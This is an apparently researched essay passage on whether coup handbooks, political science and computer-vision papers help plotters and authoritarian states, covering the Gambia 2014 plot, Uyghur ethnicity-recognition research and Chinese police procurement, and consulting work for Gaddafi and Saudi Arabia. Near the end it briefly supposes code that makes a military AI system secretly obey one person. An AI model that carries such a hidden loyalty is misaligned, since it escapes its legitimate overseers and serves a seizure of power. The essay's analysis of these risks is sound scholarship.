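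Luttwak appears to be the only source for the annotated copy, and he never received it. He told Statecraft that a Moroccan general named Dlimi had promised to give it to him but died before doing so. Even if Luttwak is accurately reporting what Dlimi told him, his "firm evidence" is only Dlimi's word about a book that nobody has produced.

Even if the copy existed, it might show only that Oufkir knew of the book. Luttwak describes a coup as the people who command a state's armed units turning them against its leaders. According to Time's sources, Oufkir instead planned an assassination, in which the plane would be shot down over water so that it would look like an accident. He also had a professional reason to study coups. Army cadets had attacked the king's birthday party the year before and killed 92 guests, and Oufkir was responsible for preventing another attack. Any notes in the margins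 could date from that work.

### Philippine mutineers and their own history

Luttwak also writes that the use of his book "has been documented" in two successive coups in the Philippines, but he cites no source. Philippine officers certainly studied earlier coups, but they wrote only about their own.

In August 1987, Colonel Gregorio Honasan led an unsuccessful revolt in Manila. An American who watched it thought it followed the plan of February 1986, when Honasan and his classmates had helped to bring down Ferdinand Marcos (*Gringo Comes to Manila*, Institute of Current World Affairs). Honasan could also have found much of that plan in Luttwak, so the resemblance alone doesn't show where he got it. But if he was repeating his own operation, he had little need of a book.

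A later generation drew on the same history. In July 2003, more than 300 officers and men occupied the Oakwood hotel in Makati to protest against corruption. Maestrecampo (2007), one of the mutineers, argued in *Some lessons learned from military interventions* that the plotters of 1986 had not really succeeded, because they had to compromise with the Church, civil society and the crowds who came out to support them.

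Another, Trillanes (2004), did cite scholarship in *Preventing Military Interventions*. His policy paper examines nine Philippine military interventions, using the official inquiry into the 1989 coup attempt and the work of the historian Alfred McCoy. He drew causes such as low pay and corrupt promotions from these sources, and argued that the government should remove these causes. He also thought some interventions might be necessary in extreme cases, so the scholarship helped him justify the mutiny too. He finished the paper ten months after the mutiny, and it does not show what he had read before the mutiny.

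### The Gambia plot of 2014

The best-documented case of plotters with a handbook comes from the Gambia. On 30 December 2014, a small group of exiles attacked the official residence of President Yahya Jammeh while he was abroad. Guards fought them off, and the survivors fled. FBI agents later found *How to Stage a Military Coup* at a defendant's house, according to *How a reviled African ruler survived a coup*, The Fatu Network's reprint of a Washington Post report.

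The owner was Alagie Barrow, a former officer in the Tennessee Army National Guard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Defendant Charged with Violating the Neutrality Act* names him as one of the operational plan's three main authors. The link is closer than in the Oufkir case because investigators found the book, and its owner helped write the plan.

There is still little sign that the book influenced the plan. Pulitzer Center's *Gambia* (2016), a magazine report based on interviews with participants, describes a six-page strategy paper by Lamin Sanneh, the group's military leader. Sanneh had trained at Sandhurst in Britain and at the National Defense University in Washington. He had also commanded the unit that guarded Jammeh, so he knew the residence and its defenders better than any author could. His paper assumed that nobody would leak the plan and that the security forces would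 not resist. Barrow's handbook warns that "it only takes one conspirator to betray a conspiracy". Barrow either had not absorbed this or could not persuade Sanneh.

Participants disagree about whether someone betrayed them. Papa Faal, who survived the attack, thought a guard tower had more men than usual. Another survivor said the guards he met seemed surprised. The FBI had told the State Department that Sanneh was travelling, and the State Department had alerted another West African government. Banka Manneh, who helped plan the coup from Atlanta, blamed the failure on Sanneh's belief that the soldiers were so tired of Jammeh that they would change sides once the shooting began. The plan counted on 160 soldiers doing so.

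FBI agent Marshall's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* lists selected items from searches of two other plotters' homes, none of them a coup handbook. At Faal's house, agents found rifle manuals and satellite images in a folder marked "top secret". At premises belonging to Cherno Njie, who financed the plot and expected to become interim president, they found documents that dealt more with governing than with seizing power: a budget, a charter for the transition to democracy, and handwritten questions such as what the plan was after a takeover.

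Jammeh's own coup in 1994 casts doubt on the idea that preparation decides whether a coup succeeds. By some accounts, he and his fellow junior officers began planning it the night before, and they succeeded. Twenty years later, Sanneh's group failed to overthrow him despite a year and a half of planning and a $221,000 budget.

### Documents from other plots

Handbooks do not feature prominently in what is publicly known about four other failed plots. In one, Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann in March 2004 while he was on his way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. Journalists compared his plot to Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Dogs of War*, but Mann, a former British special forces officer who had worked as a mercenary in Africa, already knew how to hire soldiers.

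Published analysis had a clearer role in Brazil, where it served as a pretext. In January 2023, police searching a former justice minister's home found a draft decree for overturning the election Jair Bolsonaro had lost. Bolsonaro's supporters had for years cited the jurist Ives Gandra Martins, who argued that Article 142 of the constitution lets the armed forces settle conflicts between the branches of government. His argument could help an officer believe that joining a coup was lawful, though it contained no method for carrying one out.

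German prosecutors allege that the group around Heinrich XIII Prince Reuss, whom police arrested in December 2022, took its beliefs from QAnon and the Reichsbürger movement, which denies that the German state is legitimate. The group's members expected help from a secret international alliance. Their reading seems to have given them a motive and a false idea of their chances.

Christian Malanga led a failed coup attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024. Three months earlier, he had advertised on Snapchat for "warriors" who wanted to earn $50,000 to $100,000, according to US court filings in Court Watch's *When Overthrowing a Government Goes Wrong*.

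### What decides a coup

Research on why coups succeed suggests that a general guide could give plotters only limited help. Naunihal Singh's 2014 book *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh explains the outcomes with a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they support whichever side they expect the rest of the army to support.

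Suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at 2 points and joining a failed one at −10. Staying loyal gets him 0 if the coup fails and −4 if it succeeds. If *p* is his estimate of the chance that it succeeds, he does better by joining when

2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > −4*p*

which means when *p* is above 0.625. An officer who dislikes the president will stay loyal if he thinks the coup has an even chance. If he comes to believe that its chance is 70 per cent, he will join, although his opinion of the president has not changed.

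Singh calls the plotters' attempt to create this belief "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, they try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. Rank affects who can do this, and Singh found that higher-ranking plotters succeeded more often. No book could have restored the command that Sanneh had lost almost two years before his attack.

In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the reviewer joked that after every failed coup she would wonder why the plotters hadn't read Singh's book. They might well have benefited, since some plots fail through misjudgement. But loyal officers can read the book too, and those who have will be slower to believe an announcement that the army has changed sides.

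### Whether coups spread

If plotters learn from each other, one coup should make another more likely in countries where officers are watching. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that earlier studies found contagion using methods that could not separate it from shared shocks or from coup-prone countries being close together. They used extreme bounds analysis, which repeats a statistical test with many combinations of control variables to see whether the result survives. They also argue that the mechanisms that spread mass events such as protests are unlikely to spread elite-led violence, particularly coups.

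The recent coups in Africa test this view. In October 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that there was an "epidemic" of coups (*Don't Blame Contagion for the Resurgence in Coups*, World Politics Review, 2022). Between February 2021 and February 2022 there were six successful coups and three failed attempts worldwide, all but one of them in Africa. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh, 2022) found no evidence that the coups were contagious. Singh thinks that countries already prone to coups happened to have them in the same period. He says the factors that made these countries vulnerable include recent successful coups and low economic development (*When Putsch Comes to Shove*, Inkstick Media).

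Coincidence is more plausible than it may sound. If coup attempts occurred independently at an average of five a year, about one year in fifteen would have nine or more. The nine attempts here did not fall within one calendar year, and clusters of that size are more common when any twelve-month period counts.

Singh also concludes that norms against coups have weakened since the 1990s and will probably weaken further. An officer in Burkina Faso who saw the soldiers in Mali keep power despite foreign condemnation could reasonably have expected fewer consequences for a coup of his own, but he would have learned this from the news rather than from a written guide. Luttwak's handbook had been in print for more than fifty years by 2020, so its availability cannot explain why coups became more common then.

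### Why the known cases mislead

Police search plotters' homes after a failed coup and find documents, but after a successful coup the plotters control the police. Suppose there are 100 plots, half succeed, and plotters use a handbook in 20 per cent of each half. If investigators find every handbook from the failed plots and none from the successful ones, the record will show ten plots that used a handbook, all of which failed. Someone reading that record might conclude that plots using handbooks always fail, though in this example they succeed as often as other plots.

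Successful plotters sometimes discuss their coups, but their accounts can also mislead. In the podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Singh describes coup-makers who convincingly told him they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He later learned that they had started plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier. Plotters who present a coup as a response to an emergency are unlikely to mention that they had read about coups beforehand.

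Authors have the opposite incentive, because a story about a general dying with an annotated copy sells books even when the coup failed. Reporters like such details too. NPR (2015) introduced the Gambia plot with night-vision goggles, smuggled rifles and the handbook, and its presenter took the book as a sign that the plotters were amateurs.

### Governments as readers

Luttwak's handbook may have helped governments more than plotters. He writes that security officials in more than one country told him it had prompted precautions against coups. Charles Glass, reviewing Luttwak for the *Times Literary Supplement*, thought the book as useful for stopping a coup as for starting one. Quinlivan wrote that it had "profoundly influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups".

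In the Statecraft interview, Luttwak offered what he called a "megalomaniac explanation" for a worldwide decline in coups. He said coups were very common until about two years after he published the book, then stopped because authorities everywhere had reverse-engineered it. But coups and coup attempts continued after that. There were two attempts on Hassan II, in 1971 and 1972, soldiers took power in Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976, and Singh describes coup activity as high during the Cold War. Luttwak's example of a government that did everything right is Hafez al-Assad's Syria, but Assad had taken power in a coup himself and could draw on that experience.

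His more modest claim is plausible. A security service has permanent staff who can study a book for years and apply it to every unit in the army, while most plotters get one attempt. Governments also make mistakes that staff who had studied the book might catch. Luttwak describes how the United States pressed South Korea to merge three military security agencies so that they could respond better to North Korean raids. Two years after the merger, the new agency's commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power. But Luttwak does not name the officials who told him about the book's influence. In the interview he says it led rulers to appoint relatives to command mobile forces near the capital, but he offers no evidence that any government took the idea from him.

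## Papers, patents and procurement: face and ethnicity recognition research in state surveillance

The use of engineering research is easier to trace than the use of coup handbooks, because inventors cite papers in their patents and police forces publish lists of what they want to buy. It is unusually easy to trace in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video.

Face recognition research usually reaches police use in five stages. Researchers publish a paper on, say, matching a face in a crowd to one in a database. They may also release their code, or a dataset of labelled photographs for training and testing other systems. A company adapts the method and applies for a patent, which has to describe the invention and usually cites earlier work. The company then builds a product, such as a camera that alerts an operator when it films a wanted person. Finally, a police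 force issues a tender listing the functions it needs and signs a contract. Studies of this process have mostly covered one or two stages at a time, so tracing all five requires combining several studies.

### Papers that patents cite

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) links more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025, and a press summary from Nature Asia (2025) gives the same sample sizes.

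Kalluri and colleagues first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents, the technology extracted data about people. In 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents, it extracted data about bodies or body parts, such as faces. They then searched all the patents for words that indicate surveillance, after testing each word on a random sample of ten patents.

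Patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s, and half of these were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79 per cent, so the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840.

The definition of surveillance covers gathering any data that can be connected to other people, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians might count. Part of the increase may also come from the method. If each patent has an even chance of containing one of the words, a paper's chance of counting rises from 50 per cent when one patent cites it to 75 per cent when two do. Papers from the 2010s would therefore be more likely to count if more patents cited each of them.

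A citation in a patent is good evidence that the inventors knew of a paper, but only sometimes evidence that they learned from it, because inventors cite papers to show what was already known as well as to credit methods they used. Many patents also never become products. On the other hand, citation counts can understate how much companies use the research, because the automatic matching found only 78 per cent of the citations and companies can use a method without patenting anything.

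### How much research is about watching people

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, arrived at a far lower figure. Working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they used software to identify the tasks that English-language papers addressed between 2015 and 2019. Of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers, about 14,000, or 5.5 per cent, dealt with one of six surveillance tasks:

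- recognising faces
- recognising the same person on different cameras (person re-identification)
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

The two results are compatible because the studies counted different papers. Acharya and colleagues left out general tasks, such as object detection, that are useful for surveillance and much else. Kalluri and colleagues counted a paper on any subject if a surveillance patent cited it. Many more researchers work on methods that help others watch people than on watching people itself. In the most cited re-identification paper of 2019, a Chinese team suggested that general improvements in training neural networks had done more for re-identification than methods designed for it.

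Chinese researchers wrote 36 per cent of the surveillance papers in 2015 and 42 per cent in 2019. Surveillance took up 6 per cent of their computer vision papers, compared with 4 per cent in the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8 per cent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, so China led mainly because it published so much computer vision research. Re-identification was an exception, since Chinese researchers wrote almost two-thirds of the papers on it by 2019. These counts leave out secret research and work that companies never publish, which may matter more to the police.

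### What Chinese police bought after unrest

At the other end of the chain, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied purchases. They combined three kinds of data on China:

- 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020
- almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies
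- the software that 7,837 such companies registered with the government

Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in a Chinese prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police might have been buying more in such places anyway, perhaps because the local economy was growing, so the researchers repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to just under 0.4. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

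A police chief who buys face recognition after facing a protest is clearly reacting to his own experience. He can do so without having read a paper on the technology, as long as he knows that a company sells it. One August 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang required a system covering at least 30 million people.

Showing that the purchases reduced unrest is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures during weather that usually increases it. The increase was about 25% smaller where police AI purchases up to the previous quarter were one standard deviation higher, and about 50% smaller where police had bought AI and cameras together. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

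The comparison with hospitals and schools makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run prefectures having both more technology and less unrest. But nobody assigned police AI at random, and prefectures that bought it may also have tightened control in other ways. In the simplest version of the test, the reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

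The contracts also helped the companies develop and export products. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably in part because police contracts give companies access to government data. Foreign laboratories could not have published that data, so some of what these companies know came from their government customers.

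### Classifying Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

Some researchers worked on the narrower problem of telling ethnic groups apart by their faces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces for *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018). The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the government has detained around a million people in camps.

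*PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an article by IPVM, an American research group that covers the surveillance industry, reports that researchers photographed 100 students from each of three ethnic groups at Dalian Minzu University. Using a region of the face containing the eyes, nose and mouth, software identified a student's group with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with the one-third accuracy expected from guessing.

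That is still poor for picking people out on a street. Suppose the software were 78 per cent accurate for everybody and one passer-by in 1,000 were Uyghur. Of 100,000 people filmed, it would correctly flag 78 of the 100 Uyghurs and wrongly flag almost 22,000 others. The test conditions were also much easier than those on a street, with good lighting and students facing the camera. And the three groups did not include the Han majority, from whom police usually want to distinguish Uyghurs.

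The paper attracted little attention until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted its abstract on Twitter. Coda Story, an online magazine, then found related work. Researchers had presented a method for telling Uyghur from Han faces at a Chinese biometrics conference in 2016, and Xinjiang University was building a database of at least 800 Uyghurs and Kazakhs. Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had applied the Dalian paper or the one describing the Xinjiang database.

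The dates make it unlikely that the Dalian paper prompted the state's interest in ethnicity recognition. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* describes a 2017 police standard that already contained a code for ethnicity. IPVM also found draft government guidelines from the same year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A conference paper describes how to extract ethnic features from faces |
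| 2016 | Researchers present a method for telling Uyghur from Han faces |
| 2017 | A police surveillance standard includes a code for ethnicity, and draft guidelines ask for only 70% accuracy |
| May 2018 | IPVM finds that the camera maker Hikvision offers software that labels people as minority or not |
| August 2018 | Wang and colleagues publish the Dalian paper |

Earlier papers could still have helped, since the first in the table appeared seven years before the standard. But the state had asked for the function, and at least one company was offering it, before the paper that caused the outcry came out.

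### Retractions and what publishers will act on

The publisher, Wiley, at first defended the Dalian paper, arguing in November 2019 that it was about a technology and not its uses, and that face recognition research benefits from including people who are not white. IPVM replied that the paper was not about general face recognition, and that the study itself had found the facial regions unsuitable for that purpose. The paper also discussed uses of the technology, and the Jakarta Post's *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code* (2021) quotes its claim of "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security".

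Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, pressed for a retraction. He told IPVM that researchers on surveillance technology had been "playing with fire in an arsenal" and that publishers should block some kinds of research on vulnerable groups in China. In August 2021, Curtin University in Australia found that a co-author who had worked there had not obtained informed consent or the required ethical approval, and it asked Wiley to retract the paper. The consent form had not told the students that the study would be used to identify ethnic groups.

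Wiley did not do so. It had issued an expression of concern about *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* in September 2020, and in January 2022 it added a note saying that Curtin had not approved the research. The journal's *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) reported that images from the same dataset seemed to appear in papers from 2010 and 2012, although the authors had said they collected the photographs in 2014. The expression of concern remained in place. Another publisher, the engineers' association IEEE, retracted a different study based on the faces after learning that the database no longer existed and getting no answer about consent.

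Most of Moreau's successes have been in genetics. He told the Internet Health Report (2022) that he had asked for investigations of about 60 articles and that eight had been retracted, seven on DNA profiling and one on faces. One genetics journal later retracted 18 more papers, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

These publishers acted mainly because consent or ethical approval was missing, not because of what police might do with the results. A study of Uyghur faces with proper consent forms might therefore not be retracted. The South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* reports that one publisher rejected a boycott of Chinese research and preferred to judge each paper separately. Retraction also doesn't stop people who have already read a paper from using it.

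Some of the researchers were police. Moreau told Retraction Watch that more than 100 papers on the genetics of Tibetans and Muslim minorities had a co-author from the Chinese police (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted as dozens of papers come under scrutiny for ethical violations*, 2020). Staff of the Ministry of Public Security and Xinjiang Police College also presented work at the 2018 biometrics conference in Xinjiang. Retracting such papers does not remove what the police learned from writing them.

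### Evidence of systems in use

Companies usually denied or played down selling ethnicity recognition, but documents often contradicted them. IPVM found that many police tenders required Uyghur recognition, and that Hikvision's website listed a camera that could distinguish Uyghurs from Han. Dahua, another camera maker, denied selling such a function, but Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* describes evidence that Dahua's systems had sent police "real-time Uyghur warnings".

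A confidential test report that IPVM found on Huawei's European website showed that Huawei and the facial-recognition company Megvii had tested a similar alarm together (*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, 2020). Huawei replied that this was only a test with no real-world use (Eric Weiss, *Huawei, Megvii Designed Facial Recognition System to Target Uighur Minorities*, 2020). That may be true of this product, since a test report doesn't show that police bought it.

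Hikvision said that it had removed the function in 2018. IPVM later obtained a signed $6 million contract for a system in a county of Hainan, an island province more than 3,000 kilometres from Xinjiang's capital. Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance* presents the contract as a sign that the targeting continued. A signed contract is much stronger evidence than a website listing, but it does not show how well the software worked or how often police used it.

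Police may not need ethnicity recognition to target Uyghurs. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so ordinary face recognition can reveal it by matching a face to the register. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes how police in Xinjiang screened all 23 million residents with face and number-plate cameras and flagged people with ties abroad for arrest. Flagging them required identifying individuals, which a classifier like the one in the Dalian paper cannot do.

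In December 2024, Hikvision and Dahua each announced that they were cancelling contracts in Xinjiang, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*. Dahua did not explain why, but American sanctions and pressure on foreign sales are likely reasons. Surveillance elsewhere in China has continued to develop. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that Hikvision's latest system lets officers search footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. If general models can find whatever an officer describes, specialised papers on classifying people will matter less.

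### What came from abroad

Much of the general method came from foreign research. Kalluri and colleagues found that American institutions produced more of the papers behind surveillance patents than institutions in the next several countries combined. American companies also supplied hardware, including the Nvidia chips in Hikvision's systems.

Foreign institutions also gave the work some prestige. Three prominent researchers from the United States, one of them at Microsoft, gave keynote speeches at the 2018 conference in Xinjiang, and the European publisher Springer Nature published the papers. DeepGlint, a Chinese company that advertised Uyghur recognition to police, sponsored a face recognition competition at Imperial College London until reporters asked about it in 2019.

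The parts specific to ethnicity came largely from China. Chinese universities photographed the students, and Chinese companies helped write the police standard. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) told an unofficial tribunal in London that Chinese companies had patented Uyghur face detection. Most of China's wider research on surveillance was also domestic. Acharya and colleagues counted 6,293 surveillance papers with a Chinese author between 2015 and 2019, of which 21 per cent had a foreign co-author and 8 per cent had an American one. A paper with no foreign co-author can still build on foreign methods.

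Chinese police could hardly have bought these systems in the 2010s without several decades of open research on computer vision, but almost certainly no single paper was essential, because many teams were working on the same problems. If Western laboratories had stopped publishing on face recognition in 2015, Chinese researchers would probably have lost only some time, because they already had the basic methods and wrote more than a third of the world's surveillance papers.

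### Technical and strategic knowledge

A face recognition program works the same way for a police force in Xinjiang as for the students who wrote it. The police do not have to understand the program or agree with the students, and they can test it on photographs of people they have already identified.

De Bruin's research on rival armed forces is harder for a ruler to use. He must decide whether findings from other countries apply to his own, choose officers he can trust with the plan, and carry it out while the army reacts. He cannot test the plan first, and a coup may be the first sign that he misunderstood the research. Brazil's generals commissioned a paper from Huntington and met him, but still did almost the opposite of what he advised.

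Using software also takes judgement, because people have to interpret the results, and it requires cameras and a database. Beraja and colleagues found that after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers but a larger share of them for desk work. A government that bought the software and changed nothing else would probably get much less from it.

But some political texts need little interpretation, such as the foreign laws that Georgian and Kyrgyz politicians copied. In this respect, a law or a checklist is closer to code than a theory of why soldiers obey is.

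Research in computer vision and political science also differs in who reads it. Thousands of companies follow computer vision because they hope to sell products, so a useful method can reach a police force without anyone in government looking for it. Far fewer people make a living by turning political science into plans for rulers, and a ruler has to trust them enough to tell them what he fears.

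Writing on AI-enabled coups can contain technical methods or political analysis. A paper that included working code for making a military AI system secretly obey one person would resemble face recognition research, because a plotter's engineer could run the code without understanding politics. A plotter who read an essay on which officials might resist a coup would still have to work out what his own officials would do.

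## Contracts and leaked reports: analysis that authoritarian governments buy from Western firms

A few Western firms sell advice and publicity directly to rulers. Their contracts can show what a ruler would pay for even though books and articles cost almost nothing. Most of this work stays private, but two cases became public against the firms' wishes. The Libyan opposition leaked memos by the consulting firm Monitor Group in 2009, and a Saudi dissident attached slides by the consulting firm McKinsey to a lawsuit.

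### What Monitor sold to Libya

Monitor was a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose founders included Harvard Business School professors. According to KUNC's *U.S. Firm Under Fire For Gadhafi Makeover Contract* (2011), the firm had two contracts with Muammar Gaddafi's government, under which it paid Western experts to fix Libya's economy and Gaddafi's image. For the image project, Monitor charged $250,000 a month plus up to $2.5 million in expenses (Sunlight Foundation's *US Consulting Group Working For Libya Did Not Register As Foreign Agent* (2011)).

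The project centred on bringing famous thinkers to Libya. Kumar and Zauzmer, in *Before War in Libya, Professors Advised Gaddafi*, describe a 2006 memo in which Monitor promised to choose them by how relevant their ideas were to the officials they would meet and how much they influenced American foreign policy. The first criterion suggests that Libya wanted to learn from them, and the second that it wanted American policymakers to listen to it.

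In at least one case, the Libyans seem to have cared more about fame than expertise. The law professor Philip Bobbitt told Pilkington (*Academics' chats with Gadafy return to haunt consultancy*) that he thought Monitor had proposed him and that the Libyans had asked about the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman instead.

Monitor Group's *Project to Enhance the Profile of Libya and Muammar Qadhafi* (2007), a confidential summary for the client, counts 15 visits by 12 people between July 2006 and June 2007. Francis Fukuyama, Joseph Nye, Robert Putnam and Anthony Giddens all met Gaddafi, and several visitors gave public lectures. Monitor briefed the Libyans before each visit and reported on it afterwards. *Monitoring Libya and Syria* (2011), a Boston Globe report copied on the blog Rock the Truth, says Monitor paid Nye $27,500 for one visit and Fukuyama $80,000 for two.

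Monitor's Libyan client added a second goal during the project, which was to present Gaddafi as "a thinker and intellectual". Monitor wrote a proposal for a book of his political views and did research for his son's doctoral thesis. In a 79-page presentation on the economy, it also described Libya as the world's "only functioning example of direct democracy on a national level".

Only one known piece of work comes close to advice on staying in power. Monitor supported the creation of a National Security Council, an elite military intelligence body, according to Firsthand's *Academics slam Monitor over 'nefarious' Libya work*, which relays reporting from the Boston Globe. Monitor's 2007 summary does not mention the council, so the firm's contribution is unclear.

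### What Libya got, and Monitor's defence

The visits produced access and favourable articles. Richard Perle, a former American defence official, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney after his trips. Giddens, Benjamin Barber and Andrew Moravcsik wrote about Libya in leading newspapers and magazines. After Libya released Bulgarian medics in July 2007, Monitor arranged interviews, which it said drew coverage away from the medics' "stories of torture".

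The firm's claims about its own success are less reliable. The summary estimates that as many as 6 billion "unique individuals" could have seen coverage of a televised discussion with Gaddafi in March 2007, when the world's population was under 7 billion. Monitor had apparently added up the audiences of more than 250 media outlets, which counts the same people many times. The passage on the medics still has "(X)" in place of the number of people reached, because the data had not arrived.

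This flattery may have done harm. A Dartmouth political scientist quoted by Firsthand thought the visits Gaddafi paid for convinced him that he was an important intellectual and made him more reluctant to face reality. But there is no evidence that better advice would have saved him from the 2011 uprising and NATO's bombing.

In May 2011, during the Libyan civil war, Monitor admitted to "some mistakes". A law firm it had hired found that Monitor should have registered as a foreign agent in the United States, and Monitor's chief executive resigned (Roll Call's *Monitor Group to Register Work Done for Libya, Gadhafi* (2011)). Monitor then filed its 2006 contract but stood by most of its work, as McCauley reports.

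Monitor's main defence was that it had supported reform at a promising time. This is partly convincing, because Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme in 2003 and the American and British governments were also improving relations with him. But optimism about reform does not explain why Monitor helped steer reporters away from allegations of torture or described Gaddafi's dictatorship as a democracy.

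A Monitor partner also said the visits were only a small part of a wider campaign to build civil society, according to OdishaTV's *Gaddafi paid millions to US firms to polish his image*. The visits did account for just $450,000 of the $3 million budget that Pilkington describes, but the rest was also for improving Gaddafi's image.

Some of the scholars had a better defence than the firm. Putnam said he would have stayed away had he known the programme was meant to influence public opinion. Nye pointed out to The Nation (*Professors Paid by Qaddafi*) that he had told readers of his article that Monitor had invited him and was helping Libya open its economy.

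### McKinsey's slides on Saudi critics

McKinsey advised the Saudi government so extensively that the planning ministry became known as the "Ministry of McKinsey" (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). In October 2018, the New York Times revealed that the firm had also measured Twitter reactions to the government's spending cuts.

*Complaint* (Abdulaziz, 2021) reproduces the slides, which cover 27 September to 27 October 2016, although the first reports dated them to 2015. McKinsey classified 22 per cent of the posts as negative, 5 per cent as positive and the rest as neutral. One slide lists three "major influencers" in the discussion, with between 144,000 and about 356,000 followers each.

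The statistics are poor. The last slide puts the number of registered Twitter users in Saudi Arabia at 316 million, about ten times the country's population. Another shows posts about university allowances with more than 100 times the reach of all posts about austerity, although the allowance posts are included in the austerity total. A government could not have relied on these figures, but it could have used the names without accurate statistics.

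The table shows what happened to the critics in the slides, according to the complaint.

| Person | In the slides | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Khalid al-Alkami, a writer | Major influencer | Imprisoned |
| Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada | Major influencer | Phone hacked; two brothers arrested in 2018 and tortured |
| "Ahmad", an anonymous user | Major influencer | Disappeared |
| Aesa al-Nukhifi | Quoted as an example of negative opinion | Imprisoned in March 2017 |

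The Saudi police arrested many critics in these years, and any list of the most prominent ones would probably have overlapped with the police's own list. So although the police appear to have worked through McKinsey's list, which would be decisive use, they may have chosen the same people without it.

The government also knew about Abdulaziz before 2016. It had cancelled his scholarship, apparently because of his political criticism, before he applied for asylum in 2013. In 2015, a Twitter employee recruited by Saudi agents accessed the data of nearly 6,000 users, and Abdulaziz cites both this breach and the slides as reasons for the government's increased interest in him. When police arrested his brothers, about twenty months after McKinsey finished the slides, Abdulaziz was working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered that October. Abdulaziz stresses that his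 family was safe before the slides existed, which is consistent with his claim but also with the other explanations.

### McKinsey's reply and the lawsuit

McKinsey replied that no Saudi authority had commissioned the slides, that they were meant mainly for internal use, and that they used only public information. The firm said it was "horrified by the possibility, however remote" of misuse and had seen no evidence of any. If no Saudi authority commissioned the slides, they are not an example of analysis that a government bought. However, a Responsible Statecraft review of a book by the journalists Walt Bogdanich and Michael Forsythe describes this kind of opinion research as part of the firm's work for the Saudi government.

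The argument that the information was public is weak, because somebody had to search thousands of posts and pick out three people. As one appeals judge told McKinsey's lawyer, the report "did add something to the mix". Another asked why the firm had identified influencers at all. The lawyer had no information about this, but said it would not be surprising if a firm with a Saudi office and the government as a client wrote such a report for its own use (Courthouse News).

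A federal judge dismissed Abdulaziz's case in 2021, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Abdulaziz v. McKinsey* (2022). The court held that McKinsey owed him no duty of care under New York law, even if it should have foreseen that the Saudi government would target him. McKinsey did not control that government and had no special relationship with Abdulaziz that required it to protect him.

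Other courts might have decided differently. The Volokh Conspiracy's *2d Cir.: Identifying Dissident for Saudi Government Isn't Negligent* compares the ruling with a 2003 New Hampshire case, in which the court allowed a lawsuit against a private investigator whose findings a client had used to kill someone.

Because the case never went to trial, nobody established whether Saudi officials had received the slides, so there is no proof that they even knew about them. Warren (2018), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to McKinsey, treats the Saudi government's use of the report as apparent, but it relies on the New York Times.

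### Reputation firms and their filings

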